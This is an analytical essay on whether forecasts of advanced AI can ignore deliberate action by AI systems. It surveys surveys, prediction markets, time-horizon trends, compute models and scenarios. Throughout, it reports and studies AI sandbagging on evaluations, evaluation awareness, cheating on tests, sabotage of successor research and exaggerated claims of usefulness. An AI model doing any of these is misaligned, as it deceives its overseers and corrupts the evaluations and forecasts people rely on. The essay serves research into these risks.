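# Can forecasts of advanced AI leave out deliberate action by the AI systems themselves?

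## Capability forecasts and what counts as intervention by the systems

A capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do by some date. Forecasters often make one by plotting the test scores of successive systems and extending the trend line. In early 2025, the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet was given a biology test with documents stating that a high score would prevent its deployment. In its written reasoning, the model planned to give enough wrong answers to stay under a 50% threshold.

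Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a note in 2025 titled *Claude Sonnet 3.7 (often) knows when it's in alignment evaluations*. It describes a case in which the model planned to submit wrong answers. The model then noted in its reasoning that the situation looked like a test of ethical behaviour, and it submitted correct answers. Had it kept to its plan, a forecaster charting the result would have recorded a score well below what the model could do, and nothing in the score would have shown this.

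Forecasters usually treat AI systems as objects whose capabilities can be measured and extrapolated. This simplification is natural for a system that cannot tell a test from ordinary use, but less obviously safe for one that can and that also does part of the research behind its successors.

### What a forecast consists of

Every capability forecast has a target, some evidence about present systems, a rule for extrapolating from that evidence, and a resulting date or probability. The choice of target alone can change the date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, distinguishes when a system with some ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used and when it measurably affects productivity or employment. A computer scientist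 who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

The projection rule can be very simple. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a system completes half the time. In December 2025 METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, and from 2019 to 2025 the horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months. A 40-hour working week is eight times five hours, so at that rate the horizon would reach a full week after three doublings, or 21 months, in the second half of 2027. More recent data may show a faster trend, which Sarma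 and colleagues say could bring week-long projects forward to late 2026 or early 2027. The projection is sound only if the tests captured what the systems could do and whatever drove progress until 2025 continues to do so.

### Capability, propensity and trajectory

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives both terms a mathematical form. A capability is a hidden quantity θ that explains success across tasks. On a task of difficulty b, the chance of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and a determines how steeply the curve climbs. The system succeeds half the time when θ = b, and more capability never lowers its chance of success.

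Unlike with capabilities, too much of a propensity can do as much damage as too little. The formula for propensities multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, producing a hill-shaped curve with an ideal band between a lower and an upper limit. If a system must choose among $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, the middle option is worth $15 on average, against $10 and $5 for the others. A reckless system chooses the chance of $500 and a timid one takes the $10, and both choose badly even though their arithmetic is sound. In the experiments, capabilities and propensities together predicted performance better than either alone.

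A test score reflects both a system's capability and its propensities, so a forecaster who reads it as pure capability conflates the two. On typical benchmarks the error is small because, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues observe, factors other than propensity usually dominate the result. The error is larger when the propensity concerns the test itself, such as a tendency to shape one's own test results. The battery that Romero and colleagues released covers 28 propensities, from risk aversion to need for power, but does not include that tendency.

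The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, define capability in a way that allows for deliberate action by AI systems. They hold that a model can do something if, under some set of conditions, it would reliably succeed whenever it "tried". A model tries to do a task, in their sense, if aiming at the task is the best explanation of its output, which involves no claim about a mind. Under the behavioural check they propose, a model that answers 57 to "23 + 34" is trying to add if its answer changes when 23 becomes 24 and stays the same when "plus" replaces "+". A model told to output 57 whatever the question fails the check, although its answer is right. Wrong answers given without an attempt are not evidence against the capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws a similar distinction between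 competence (having a capability) and performance (showing it).

The behavioural check can misclassify deliberate failure as inability. A model might add correctly but report the sum plus one. Asked for 23 + 34, it would answer 58 however the question was worded, and 59 if 23 were changed to 24. The check would class it as a model that tries to add and cannot. Harding and Sharadin concede that behaviour alone never settles which explanation is best, and that an evaluator may have to look inside the model.

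The trajectory is the path that capability follows across the field, rather than within any one model, as new systems replace old ones. It depends on money, chips, data and research labour. A system can change the trajectory without changing its own abilities, for instance by doing poor work on its successor.

### Deliberate intervention

Deliberate intervention is behaviour by the system being forecast that changes the measurement, the course of development or the response to a forecast, and that occurs because it has that effect. The system may choose the behaviour for its effect when planning, as in the biology test, or training may have selected for it.

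Counting an AI system's behaviour as intervention does not require claiming that the system is conscious or has desires. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is enough for a system to behave as if it were reasoning strategically, however the behaviour arises. The paper gives the example of weeds that came to look like crops because farmers pulled up the ones that did not. It also describes a case closer to AI, in which researchers breeding digital organisms wanted to keep replication rates low and checked the rates in particular test episodes. The test failed because the organisms, without planning anything, evolved to replicate fast in every episode except those.

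This "as if" standard includes cases that few people would ordinarily call deliberate, such as a simulated robot hand that learned from human ratings to look as though it were grasping an object. Including them is reasonable for forecasting, because a trend line fitted to distorted scores is wrong by the same amount whether a plan or a training process produced the distortion.

One way to test whether a system behaves as it does because of the behaviour's effect is to change what the system takes its situation to be and see whether the behaviour changes. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers edited models' written reasoning. The models withheld or distorted information more often when the researchers removed thoughts about being evaluated, and less often when they added such thoughts. This method detects behaviour that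 depends on the circumstances, but it would miss a habit that earlier training had fixed in place and that persisted after the conditions that produced it had changed.

Ordinary errors can mislead evaluators, but that effect doesn't explain why they occur. GPT-4 once appeared to get worse at a coding task because a superficial change in the format of its answers caused them to be scored incorrectly. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes an older model, Claude 3 Sonnet, that often denied being able to draw pictures out of text characters, although it could. Such a denial misleads evaluators, but it counts as an error unless there is evidence that the habit persists because it misleads them.

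Benchmark contamination, where test questions end up in the training data, also doesn't count as intervention by the system, because it inflates the score without any deliberate action by the model. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option on a widely used knowledge test 57% of the time.

Interference by developers is harder to separate from intervention by the systems. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and switch to a low-emission mode while it lasted, and Kovařík and colleagues use the cars to illustrate "as if" strategy. For a forecaster, this case is different because people chose the trick, so audits and penalties aimed at people can deal with it. The same is true of Meta, which submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard and released a substantially different one. The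 distinction is less clear when a company rewards high scores in training without checking how the system gets them. If the system then learns to game tests without anyone asking it to, the result counts as intervention by the system, because training selected the behavior.

### Four routes into a forecast

AI systems can affect a capability forecast most directly by changing the test results it relies on. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a catalogue of risks, describes sandbagging, in which a system strategically underperforms on an evaluation. It gives as a motive the extra scrutiny that highly capable systems face under frameworks such as the EU AI Act. Systems can also cheat by exploiting the test to raise their scores. Preliminary research summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) indicates that under certain circumstances systems can detect that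 they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, which makes their behaviour after release harder to predict.

AI systems can also change the research that produces the next systems. In Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers trained OpenAI's o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, to represent a future model that might acquire such a goal on its own.

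A capable system could also act in the wider world by obtaining money or computing power, persuading people or influencing policy, all of which in turn affect how fast AI advances. Sarma and colleagues allow that sufficiently capable systems might shorten the time between invention and wide use by "strategically facilitating their own deployment".

The last route is for an AI system to respond to the forecast itself. People already respond to forecasts in ways that change the outcome. Moore's law, for example, began as an observation about computer chips and became a schedule that the industry worked to keep. An AI system that reads forecasts or helps write them could also change the outcome. Language models have already helped with the writing, drafting most of the text of the RAND review.

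Along any of these routes, the effect can go in either direction, so a forecaster who suspects intervention cannot correct for it by pushing every date back. Systems could speed research up if they want more capable successors, or slow it down if they don't. With a seven-month doubling time, the forecast date would be seven months too late if every model on METR's chart showed half its true horizon, and seven months too early if every model cheated to double its horizon. A shortfall that grew with capability would distort the forecast more, because it would flatten the trend line and the error would grow with each further year of extrapolation. A model might also hide an ability for a while and then use it, which would appear on the chart as a sudden jump.

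### Leaving intervention out

A forecaster can leave intervention out by making its absence a condition of the forecast. For example, they might predict that agents will complete week-long projects by 2027, provided that no system distorts the tests or the research. They are then making no claim about how likely that condition is to hold. A forecaster who judges intervention negligible is making a stronger claim, that intervention is improbable or that its effect would be too small to matter, and needs evidence for it.

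Many readers will find forecasts that don't mention deliberate action by the AI systems, and will have to guess whether the forecaster assumed there would be none or judged it unlikely. Sarma and colleagues state that their analysis assumes continued investment, scaling and improvement. They list what could break the trend: a technical plateau, computing bottlenecks, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation, but no action by the systems. Kovařík and colleagues find a similar omission in testing, which has implicitly relied on systems that neither understand their situation nor respond to it strategically.

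The argument that near-term forecasts can safely leave out deliberate action by AI systems is that the behaviour observed so far has been limited. In September 2025 Apollo Research found no evidence of models proactively pursuing longer-term misaligned goals. Covert actions were mostly reactive, and the models often misjudged the purpose of a test. OpenAI described seriously harmful scheming as a future risk, which it expected to grow as systems take on longer and more consequential tasks. These findings concern o3, o4-mini and their contemporaries. They may not generalise far, because in the same study the share of samples in which the model wrote about being under evaluation rose from 2.0% to 20.6% over one OpenAI training run that aimed only at capability.

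Others would accept the omission over any time span, as long as the forecaster states it. Every forecast holds something fixed, and Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic scenarios. A practical objection is that someone who has to act on the forecast still needs to know how likely the condition is to hold.

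A stricter view is that forecasts cannot leave out deliberate action by AI systems above some level of capability. Kovařík and colleagues make this argument about tests, which they expect to become uninformative if evaluators keep ignoring strategic behaviour. Forecasts based on such tests would then be uninformative too. They take several objections seriously: developers may always manage to build tests that a system cannot tell from real use, they may learn to detect scheming from a model's internal workings, or it may be sensible to wait for more evidence before worrying. They answer the last objection by arguing that scheming might go unnoticed when it came and that remedies take time to develop. Anyone who holds this view must also explain where the critical level lies, and evaluators would learn that a system had reached it mainly from tests that the system could distort.

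## What each forecasting method assumes about the systems' behaviour

Forecasters estimate when advanced AI will arrive by surveying researchers, running prediction markets, extending trends in test results, modelling the supply of computing power or writing scenarios. These methods use different evidence, so deliberate action by AI systems would distort each one at a different point. Some forecasters attach a condition to their forecasts that happens to rule out some of this action, though they usually had wars or governments in mind.

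### Surveys of researchers

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. To produce a forecast from the answers, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three pairs of years and probabilities, then averaged the curves (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). The average curves reach a 50% probability in 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and in 2116 for full automation of labour. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods, but in early 2026 the RAND review still treated the 2023 round as the latest.

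Only the question about tasks carried a condition, which was that respondents assume "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire doesn't define disruption before asking the question, and AI Impacts kept the wording in 2023, so respondents had to decide for themselves what counted.

The forecast is conditional on human science avoiding large negative disruptions, and some deliberate actions by AI systems would plainly count as such disruptions. Examples are causing a catastrophe or shutting down laboratories. Sabotaging research would also count if it were bad enough, although the word "human" leaves room for doubt. If AI systems did most of the research and did it badly on purpose, human scientists could carry on as before while progress slowed. Speeding research up would not count, because that disruption isn't negative. Sandbagging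 would not count either, because science goes on undisturbed when a model hides an ability in a test. The condition therefore excludes the largest and most visible ways of slowing progress and leaves the others in the forecast.

The question about full automation had no such condition, so its answers should already allow for whatever disruption respondents expected. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) mention this as one conceivable reason why the two dates are 69 years apart. It is unlikely to be the main one. Respondents gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, and a straight line between those points gives about 15% by 2047. Even if the true figure was 20%, and full automation without disruption would be as likely as the task milestone (50% by 2047), the chance of no disruption could be at most 40%, because half of it cannot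 exceed 20%. Respondents would therefore have had to think a major disruption of science before 2047 at least 60% likely.

Grace and colleagues offer other explanations. Respondents considered specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before the question about all jobs, and some may have thought that question was about when employers would adopt AI. Sarma and colleagues also read it that way. They describe the 2116 date as one that requires economic deployment, although AI Impacts had told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption".

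For 39 tasks, AI Impacts defined "feasible" to mean that one of the best-funded laboratories could produce a system for the task within a year if it wanted to. This separates what laboratories could build from what they would choose to build, but it does not cover a system that could do the task and would not. On Harding and Sharadin's account of capability, such a system still has the ability, so its refusal would not make the forecast false. But the refusal could mislead the respondents, who form their views partly from test results and from using the systems.

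AI Impacts also asked the same researchers directly about misbehaviour by AI systems. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that some leading systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Respondents were divided over whether any would "take actions to attain power", the only one of eleven traits that the median respondent put below an even chance. The mean estimate of the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was 19%, and the median was 10%. None of these answers is used to calculate the dates, so a respondent could expect power-seeking systems by 2043 and still give a date for the task milestone as though systems had no influence on it.

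It is hard to judge how much sandbagging would affect a survey, because the wording of the questions changes the forecast dates so much. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put a 50% chance of the task milestone 17 years away on average, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. If sandbagging misled respondents by a year or two, the error would be hard to detect beside that difference.

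### Prediction markets

On forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Manifold, many people predict an event, and a scoring rule or a market rewards those who are accurate. Sarma and colleagues report that between 2020 and early 2026, the Metaculus community's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, moved from about 2070 to about 2033.

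Somebody has to decide when such an event has happened, so the site writes a resolution rule, a checkable description of what settles the question. The rule necessarily describes something narrower than general intelligence in a broad sense, and so easier to reach. Sarma and colleagues think that markets probably give earlier dates than surveys for this reason alone.

A market forecast needs no assumption about deliberate action by AI systems, because the price covers every way in which the event might come about or fail to. But the event can differ from the ability it is meant to measure. Suppose a question resolves "yes" if an AI system passes a certain test by the end of 2028. Traders think there is a 60% chance that a system with the ability will exist by then, and a 10% chance that such a system would fail on purpose. If no such system exists, they think there is a 5% chance that another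 system would pass by cheating. The correct price is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 56%. Someone who reads the price as the chance that the ability will exist is wrong by four points, and the price doesn't show how much of the difference comes from deliberate failure and how much from cheating. With other probabilities, the two effects could cancel, and the price would equal the chance that the ability will exist.

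The resolution rule is the part of a prediction market most exposed to the systems' behaviour. If the rule depends on one benchmark, one system's behaviour on that test can settle the question. A rule that requires lasting commercial use would be harder to satisfy by cheating. It would also be harder to block by sandbagging, because other companies' systems could do the work instead. Long-range markets are also thinly traded, because a bet on 2040 ties up money until 2040. Sarma and colleagues warn that well-funded participants with a stake in AI companies could move prices in such markets to influence public discussion of AI timelines.

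### Extending the time-horizon trend

To extend METR's time-horizon trend, a forecaster needs only the current horizon and the time it takes to double. Both come from tests of AI agents, so this method relies more directly than any other on the systems' own behaviour. Sarma and colleagues warn that such a measure becomes less reliable once developers optimise for it.

The forecast is especially sensitive to the doubling time. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, puts the full automation of coding at a leading AI company in 2034, given a purely exponential trend and Kokotajlo's other settings. With a doubling time of about four months, which seems to fit recent systems, the date moves to 2030.

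Sandbagging would have to grow quickly to make a horizon that doubles every four months look like one that doubles every seven. In a year, the first grows eightfold and the second about 3.3-fold, so systems would have to show about 41% of their true horizon after one year and 17% after two. Evaluators might well notice a shortfall of that size, for instance because customers would be using the systems for far longer tasks than the systems had managed in tests. A smaller shortfall would be harder to spot and would still shift the forecast date by months.

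Deliberate failure could sometimes lengthen the measured horizon. METR derives the horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve to a system's successes and failures. Kokotajlo points out that, with this method, getting worse at some group of tasks can lengthen a system's reported horizon, and improving can shorten it. He doubts that this makes much difference in practice, but a system that deliberately failed some tasks could raise or lower the estimate, depending on which ones it chose.

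Kokotajlo is more worried that the measurements will stop. Longer tasks are more expensive to build and to time with human professionals, and in December 2025 he feared that METR might largely give up on measuring horizons by 2027. A forecaster would then have to extrapolate from older systems' results. Those results might be more trustworthy, if older systems were less able to recognise a test, but they would not show whether newer systems had left the trend.

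### Compute-based models

Some forecasters start from the supply of computing power (compute), which no AI system can change by failing a test. The best-known early example is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra for the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system, one with an effect as large as the Industrial Revolution. Her reference points were the computing power of the human brain, the computation a person performs over a lifetime and the computation that took place over the whole of evolution. She then projected spending, hardware prices and the efficiency of algorithms to estimate the year in which developers could afford that much compute. The median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to around 2040.

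Tom Davidson's 2023 model and GATE, a 2025 model from the research group Epoch AI, keep this way of setting the requirement and add a feedback loop. Both divide the research behind AI into many tasks and estimate how much AI has to advance to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. As the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes the calculation, the amount of research done depends on the share of tasks automated and the compute available for running AI workers and experiments. Research makes software more efficient, but each gain is harder to achieve than the last. Each model then multiplies software efficiency by training compute to get "effective compute", and the milestone arrives when effective compute reaches the requirement. Davidson's model originally gave 2040 for AGI, and with newer data it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE gives 2034 with its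 median settings.

In a forecast based on effective compute, sabotage by AI systems would appear as slower growth in software efficiency. In an invented example, the milestone requires 1,000 times today's effective compute, training compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year and reaches the requirement in about 2.8 years. If AI systems secretly did such poor research that software efficiency grew only 1.7-fold a year, it would take about 3.6 years. If they stopped software progress altogether, it would take about five years, because training compute would still grow. Growth in training compute therefore limits how long sabotage can delay the milestone, unless the AI systems also interfere with the supply of chips or money.

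The limit is less reassuring where software accounts for most of the progress, as in most simulations of the AI Futures Model. There is no similar limit in the other direction, since systems that wanted capable successors could put more effort into the research than the forecaster had assumed. A forecaster using this type of model would have to represent either case by changing the productivity of automated researchers, and there is little evidence for that number even when the systems cooperate.

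Compute-based models also depend partly on test results, because measuring efficiency (the amount of compute needed to reach a given level of performance) requires a test of performance. Still, their evidence generally depends less directly on the systems' behaviour than a benchmark score does. Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends and capital investment as highly robust signals, the continuation of scaling laws (the regular improvement of models with more compute and data) as moderately robust, and specific dates as weak. Their ranking would be much the same if they had had deliberate action in mind, because a company's spending on chips is hard for a model to disguise, while a predicted year depends on everything the model might have influenced.

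Davidson also tried a method that needs no data on the abilities of AI systems, so a model could not distort the forecast by failing a test. His 2021 framework estimates the chance of AGI from the record of past attempts, starting from Laplace's rule of succession. After n failures and no success, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of succeeding. With one attempt a year and 70 years of failure, next year's chance would be 1/72, about 1.4%. Davidson varied the starting assumptions and what counts as an attempt, and got central dates from the 2030s to the middle of the century. The method's weakness is that it compares AI with earlier technologies, none of which could do part of the research on its own successor or obstruct that research.

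### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model combines the time-horizon trend with a compute-based model, and its structure shows most clearly where assumptions about the systems' behaviour enter. The first of three stages in the December 2025 version estimates when an "automated coder" will arrive, an AI that could replace a leading project's entire coding staff. The modellers extend METR's trend to the horizon they think such an AI would need, then adjust for slower growth in compute and labour, for the help AI already gives researchers, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

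The second stage runs from the automated coder to an AI that makes every human researcher obsolete. The most important quantity in this stage is "research taste", meaning skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. The third stage covers such systems improving themselves, up to superintelligence, which the modellers define as AI much better than the best humans at almost all mental work. They run the model many times with different settings to get a range of dates.

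Research taste is a skill in this model, like coding. Forecasters can usually assume that a human researcher who is good at choosing experiments will choose useful ones. But an AI system with excellent taste and a reason to delay its successor could choose experiments that looked promising and led nowhere, and it would do this better than a system with poor taste. By the third stage, the work would no longer need human researchers, so perhaps none would be in a position to notice.

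The modellers use a ratio, b, for how long each doubling of research speed takes compared with the one before, if research taste were the only thing improving. When b is below 1, progress keeps getting faster. Lifland's median settings put b at 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, but b is below 1 in 38% of simulations. Small differences in b have large effects. If the first doubling took six months, five doublings would take about 17 months with b at 0.7 and about 45 months with b at 1.2. The modellers estimated how fast taste improves from how quickly AI has passed through the range of human performance on various measures. If systems underperformed on those measures, or later worked less hard than they could, the estimate of b would be wrong and the calculation would not reveal it.

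Kokotajlo and Lifland both adjusted the model's output to reach their final forecasts. Lifland moved the median date for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of data. Kokotajlo moved it from 2029 to 2030, partly out of general caution. Neither gives deliberate action by AI systems as a reason, though they had almost certainly thought of it, since both had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario whose supporting research includes work on what goals future AI agents will have. Lifland's allowance for unknown mistakes might cover such action, but a reader can't tell how much of his extra year and a half, if any, is for that.

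By mid-2026 the modellers had made their dates explicitly conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. They gave government intervention to slow AI down as an example of what this condition excludes. Previously, some of them had allowed for slowdowns and others had assumed none. They thought a conditional forecast was more informative than one that tried to guess how likely various degrees of slowdown were.

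Whether the condition also excludes sabotage by AI systems depends on what "technically" means. If it means that nobody holds development back, the condition excludes sabotage, which is one way of holding it back. If it means that development goes as fast as the available technology allows, then systems that can't be trusted to do good research are part of that technology, and the forecast has to include the delay they cause. The second reading seems closer to how engineers use the word, and it fits one modeller's remark that problems with alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) could become the bottleneck on the way to an automated coder. Neither reading covers sandbagging, in which AI systems deliberately underperform on tests. Development could go as fast as possible, so that the condition held, and a modeller who relied on those tests would still predict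 too late a date.

The mid-2026 version also depends less on tests. Besides time horizons, it can use the revenue of the leading AI company or "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The modellers prefer uplift. One modeller puts uplift at 2 in mid-2026, assumes that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and expects an automated coder when uplift reaches 20. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

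Uplift has an advantage for a forecaster worried about sandbagging because it measures work delivered. If a system withholds effort from its users, uplift falls and research slows, so the lower figure is correct for the forecast. However, much of the evidence on uplift comes from asking engineers how much AI helps them, and people overestimate this. Sarma and colleagues describe a METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. An AI system that deliberately exaggerated its usefulness would therefore easily convince its users.

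### Scenarios

Scenario writers describe several possible futures, often without giving probabilities, so they can include deliberate action by AI systems without estimating how likely it is. In February 2026, the OECD set out four trajectories for AI up to 2030. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published that June, lists whether AI remains controllable as a critical uncertainty, so unlike the survey and the AI Futures Model, it presents the systems' behaviour as an open question. It does not explain how a loss of control would change the pace of AI progress, or whether planners could detect it in the measurements.

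A few models go further and represent the behaviour itself. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, includes two scenarios from an essay by the researcher Paul Christiano about how advanced AI might go wrong. In one, people gradually lose the ability to measure whether they are getting what they want from AI, and the systems eventually stop cooperating with attempts to improve oversight. In the other, AI development produces patterns of influence-seeking behaviour. The paper examines whether people can keep AI governable rather than when AI will gain particular abilities, but it shows that modellers can include non-cooperation in their equations. Choosing realistic values for it is harder because almost no data exist.

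### Strategic behaviour in the review literature

RAND's review, by Sarma and colleagues, sets out to document the weaknesses of every major forecasting method, but the sources of error it lists do not include strategic behaviour by AI systems, whether sandbagging, deception or evaluation awareness. The review finds that benchmarks reach their ceiling within months, test questions leak into training data, and it is often unclear what a high score means. It also finds that single teams build the influential models, which nobody has systematically replicated. Forecasters have no track record on AGI because it has not happened, and their forecasts can change the events they predict.

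The review discusses gaming only by people. One of its cases is FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field needs clearer disclosure of funding and more independent evaluators.

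The review's definition of AGI may partly explain why it omits deliberate action by AI systems. It defines AGI by measurable performance on economically valuable work and sets aside definitions based on the independent pursuit of goals. This is sensible for a review that has to compare dates from many sources, but it also makes it easy to think of AI systems in terms of performance and leave their goals to a separate discussion about safety.

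The omission affects the remedies that Sarma and colleagues recommend, which are tests with fresh questions every month, secret question sets under strict access controls and evaluators outside the AI companies. These measures counter memorised answers and developers who tune a model to a known test, but they do little about sandbagging, since a model can deliberately fail a secret question as easily as a public one. They also recommend that AI companies track how much of their own research AI agents carry out, including the agents' error rates and the share of code they write. Such records would be valuable for forecasting, but an agent that made mistakes on purpose would appear in them to have limited ability.

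In their review, Sarma and colleagues also propose "red teams", groups that attack a forecast by constructing situations in which it fails. These teams could fill the gap without any new method, by asking how a given date would change if the systems had hidden a third of their ability or had done a tenth of their research badly. The review is not a systematic survey of everything written on the subject, and researchers who work on testing, such as Kovařík and colleagues, discuss strategic behaviour at length. People who design tests seem to have taken up the concern before most of those who turn test results into dates.

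The table compares the methods by where they would be most exposed to deliberate action by AI systems.

| Method | Main input | Treatment of intervention | Step most exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, every task (2047) | Researchers' judgement | Stated condition, limited to major negative disruption of human science | Test results and experience that shape respondents' views |
| Survey, full automation of labour (2116) | Researchers' judgement | Silent | The same, plus respondents' own guesses about disruption |
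| Prediction markets | Traders' probabilities | Included in the price, but not separately visible | The event that settles the question |
| Time-horizon extrapolation | Agents' success on timed tasks | No separate term | Measured horizon and doubling time |
| Cotra's 2020 model | Compute, spending, brain estimates | No direct role for test behaviour in the brain-based requirement | Projected efficiency of algorithms |
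| Davidson's 2023 model and GATE | Compute and share of research tasks automated | Would have to enter through the productivity of automated research | Growth in software efficiency |
| AI Futures Model | Time horizons, compute and labour; by mid-2026 also coding uplift and revenue | Stated condition on the pace of development, unclear on sabotage and not covering sandbagging | Research taste once AI replaces human researchers |
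| UK government scenarios | Critical uncertainties | Left open, as the question of whether AI remains controllable | Link between loss of control and the pace of progress |
| EleutherAI's model | Assumed dynamics of oversight and influence | Modelled | Values chosen for non-cooperation |

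## What a forecast conditional on no intervention means

A forecaster who assumes that AI systems will not intervene is answering a narrower question than whether a milestone will arrive. The difference depends on what the assumption rules out and how likely it is to hold. A well-known philosophical argument about advanced AI relies on such an assumption.

### Absent defeaters

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better machine still, and so on. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers broke this argument into three steps: human-level AI will exist within centuries, AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades, and within further decades there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each step includes the proviso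 "absent defeaters".

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Chalmers calls some defeaters situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational, meaning that those who could build the next system do not want to, or that someone tries to stop them. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might block the creation of such systems, the consensus was that it would not, because blocking them would make a foreign power more likely to build them first.

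AI systems can be defeaters of either kind. They could cause a disaster that ends technological progress. They could also be disinclined to build successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they realise that successors are not in their interests. They might be able to stop anyone else from building successors too. A system that declines to build successors to protect its own interests is intervening deliberately, but if it declines because its designers ruled that work out, it is closer to an instrument of human policy.

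One reply is that a single system keen to build successors would be enough, even if everyone else were reluctant. Chalmers accepts that this may be right if that system comes first, but thinks other systems might restrain one that came later. He considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind, but gives no probability for them and says only that it is far from obvious that there will be any defeaters.

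An obvious complaint about a prediction of the form "this will happen unless something stops it" is that it can never be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) explains the same difficulty with scientific laws that hold only "other things being equal". "Birds can fly" is false because some birds cannot, but adding "unless something prevents them" risks making it true whatever birds do. Listing the exceptions would solve the problem, but for birds no finite list is complete.

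Chalmers avoids the complaint by defining "defeater" narrowly, so that not everything that would prevent superintelligence counts as one. If successive generations of AI improved by 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, progress would level off without a defeater, and the prediction would be false. It would also be false if people were not intelligent enough to design anything more intelligent than themselves.

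The time limits also make the prediction more specific. The economist Robin Hanson objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter, since human intelligence was already rising by other means. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered that IQ scores rising by three points a decade would add only 90 points in 300 years, far less than his conclusion requires.

The prediction therefore has content, but it is more about what intelligent systems can bring about than about what will happen. When the philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that some catastrophe would probably come before superintelligence, Chalmers was content with the limited conclusion that superintelligence will arrive if no defeater prevents it. This conclusion is enough for a philosophical argument, but not for someone deciding how to prepare.

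### From a conditional forecast to an overall probability

Let p be the probability that a milestone arrives by some date if no AI system intervenes, and let q be the probability that a system does intervene. Let r be the probability that the milestone arrives if a system intervenes. The law of total probability combines the two cases, weighting each by how likely it is:

overall probability = p(1 − q) + rq

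A forecaster who assumes no intervention has an estimate of p but usually not of r. Because r is a probability, the overall probability is lowest when r is 0, at p(1 − q), and highest when r is 1, at p(1 − q) + q. The width of this range is always q. For example, if p is 0.6 and q is 0.2, the overall probability lies between 0.48 and 0.68.

In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) derives the same bound for data with some outcomes missing. In a survey, q would be the share of people who did not answer. Questioning more people does not narrow the range if the same share does not answer. Similarly, consulting more forecasters or running more simulations might improve the estimate of p but would still leave a range of width q.

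Anyone who reads the conditional 0.6 as the overall probability assumes that the milestone is just as likely with intervention as without it, or r = p. Survey researchers make the same kind of assumption when they treat people who did not answer as similar to those who did. Manski considers this rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. His "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. Weaker assumptions can still narrow the range of possible probabilities. If a forecaster could show that the milestone is no more likely with intervention than without it, but at least half as likely, r would lie between 0.3 and 0.6 and the overall probability between 0.54 and 0.60.

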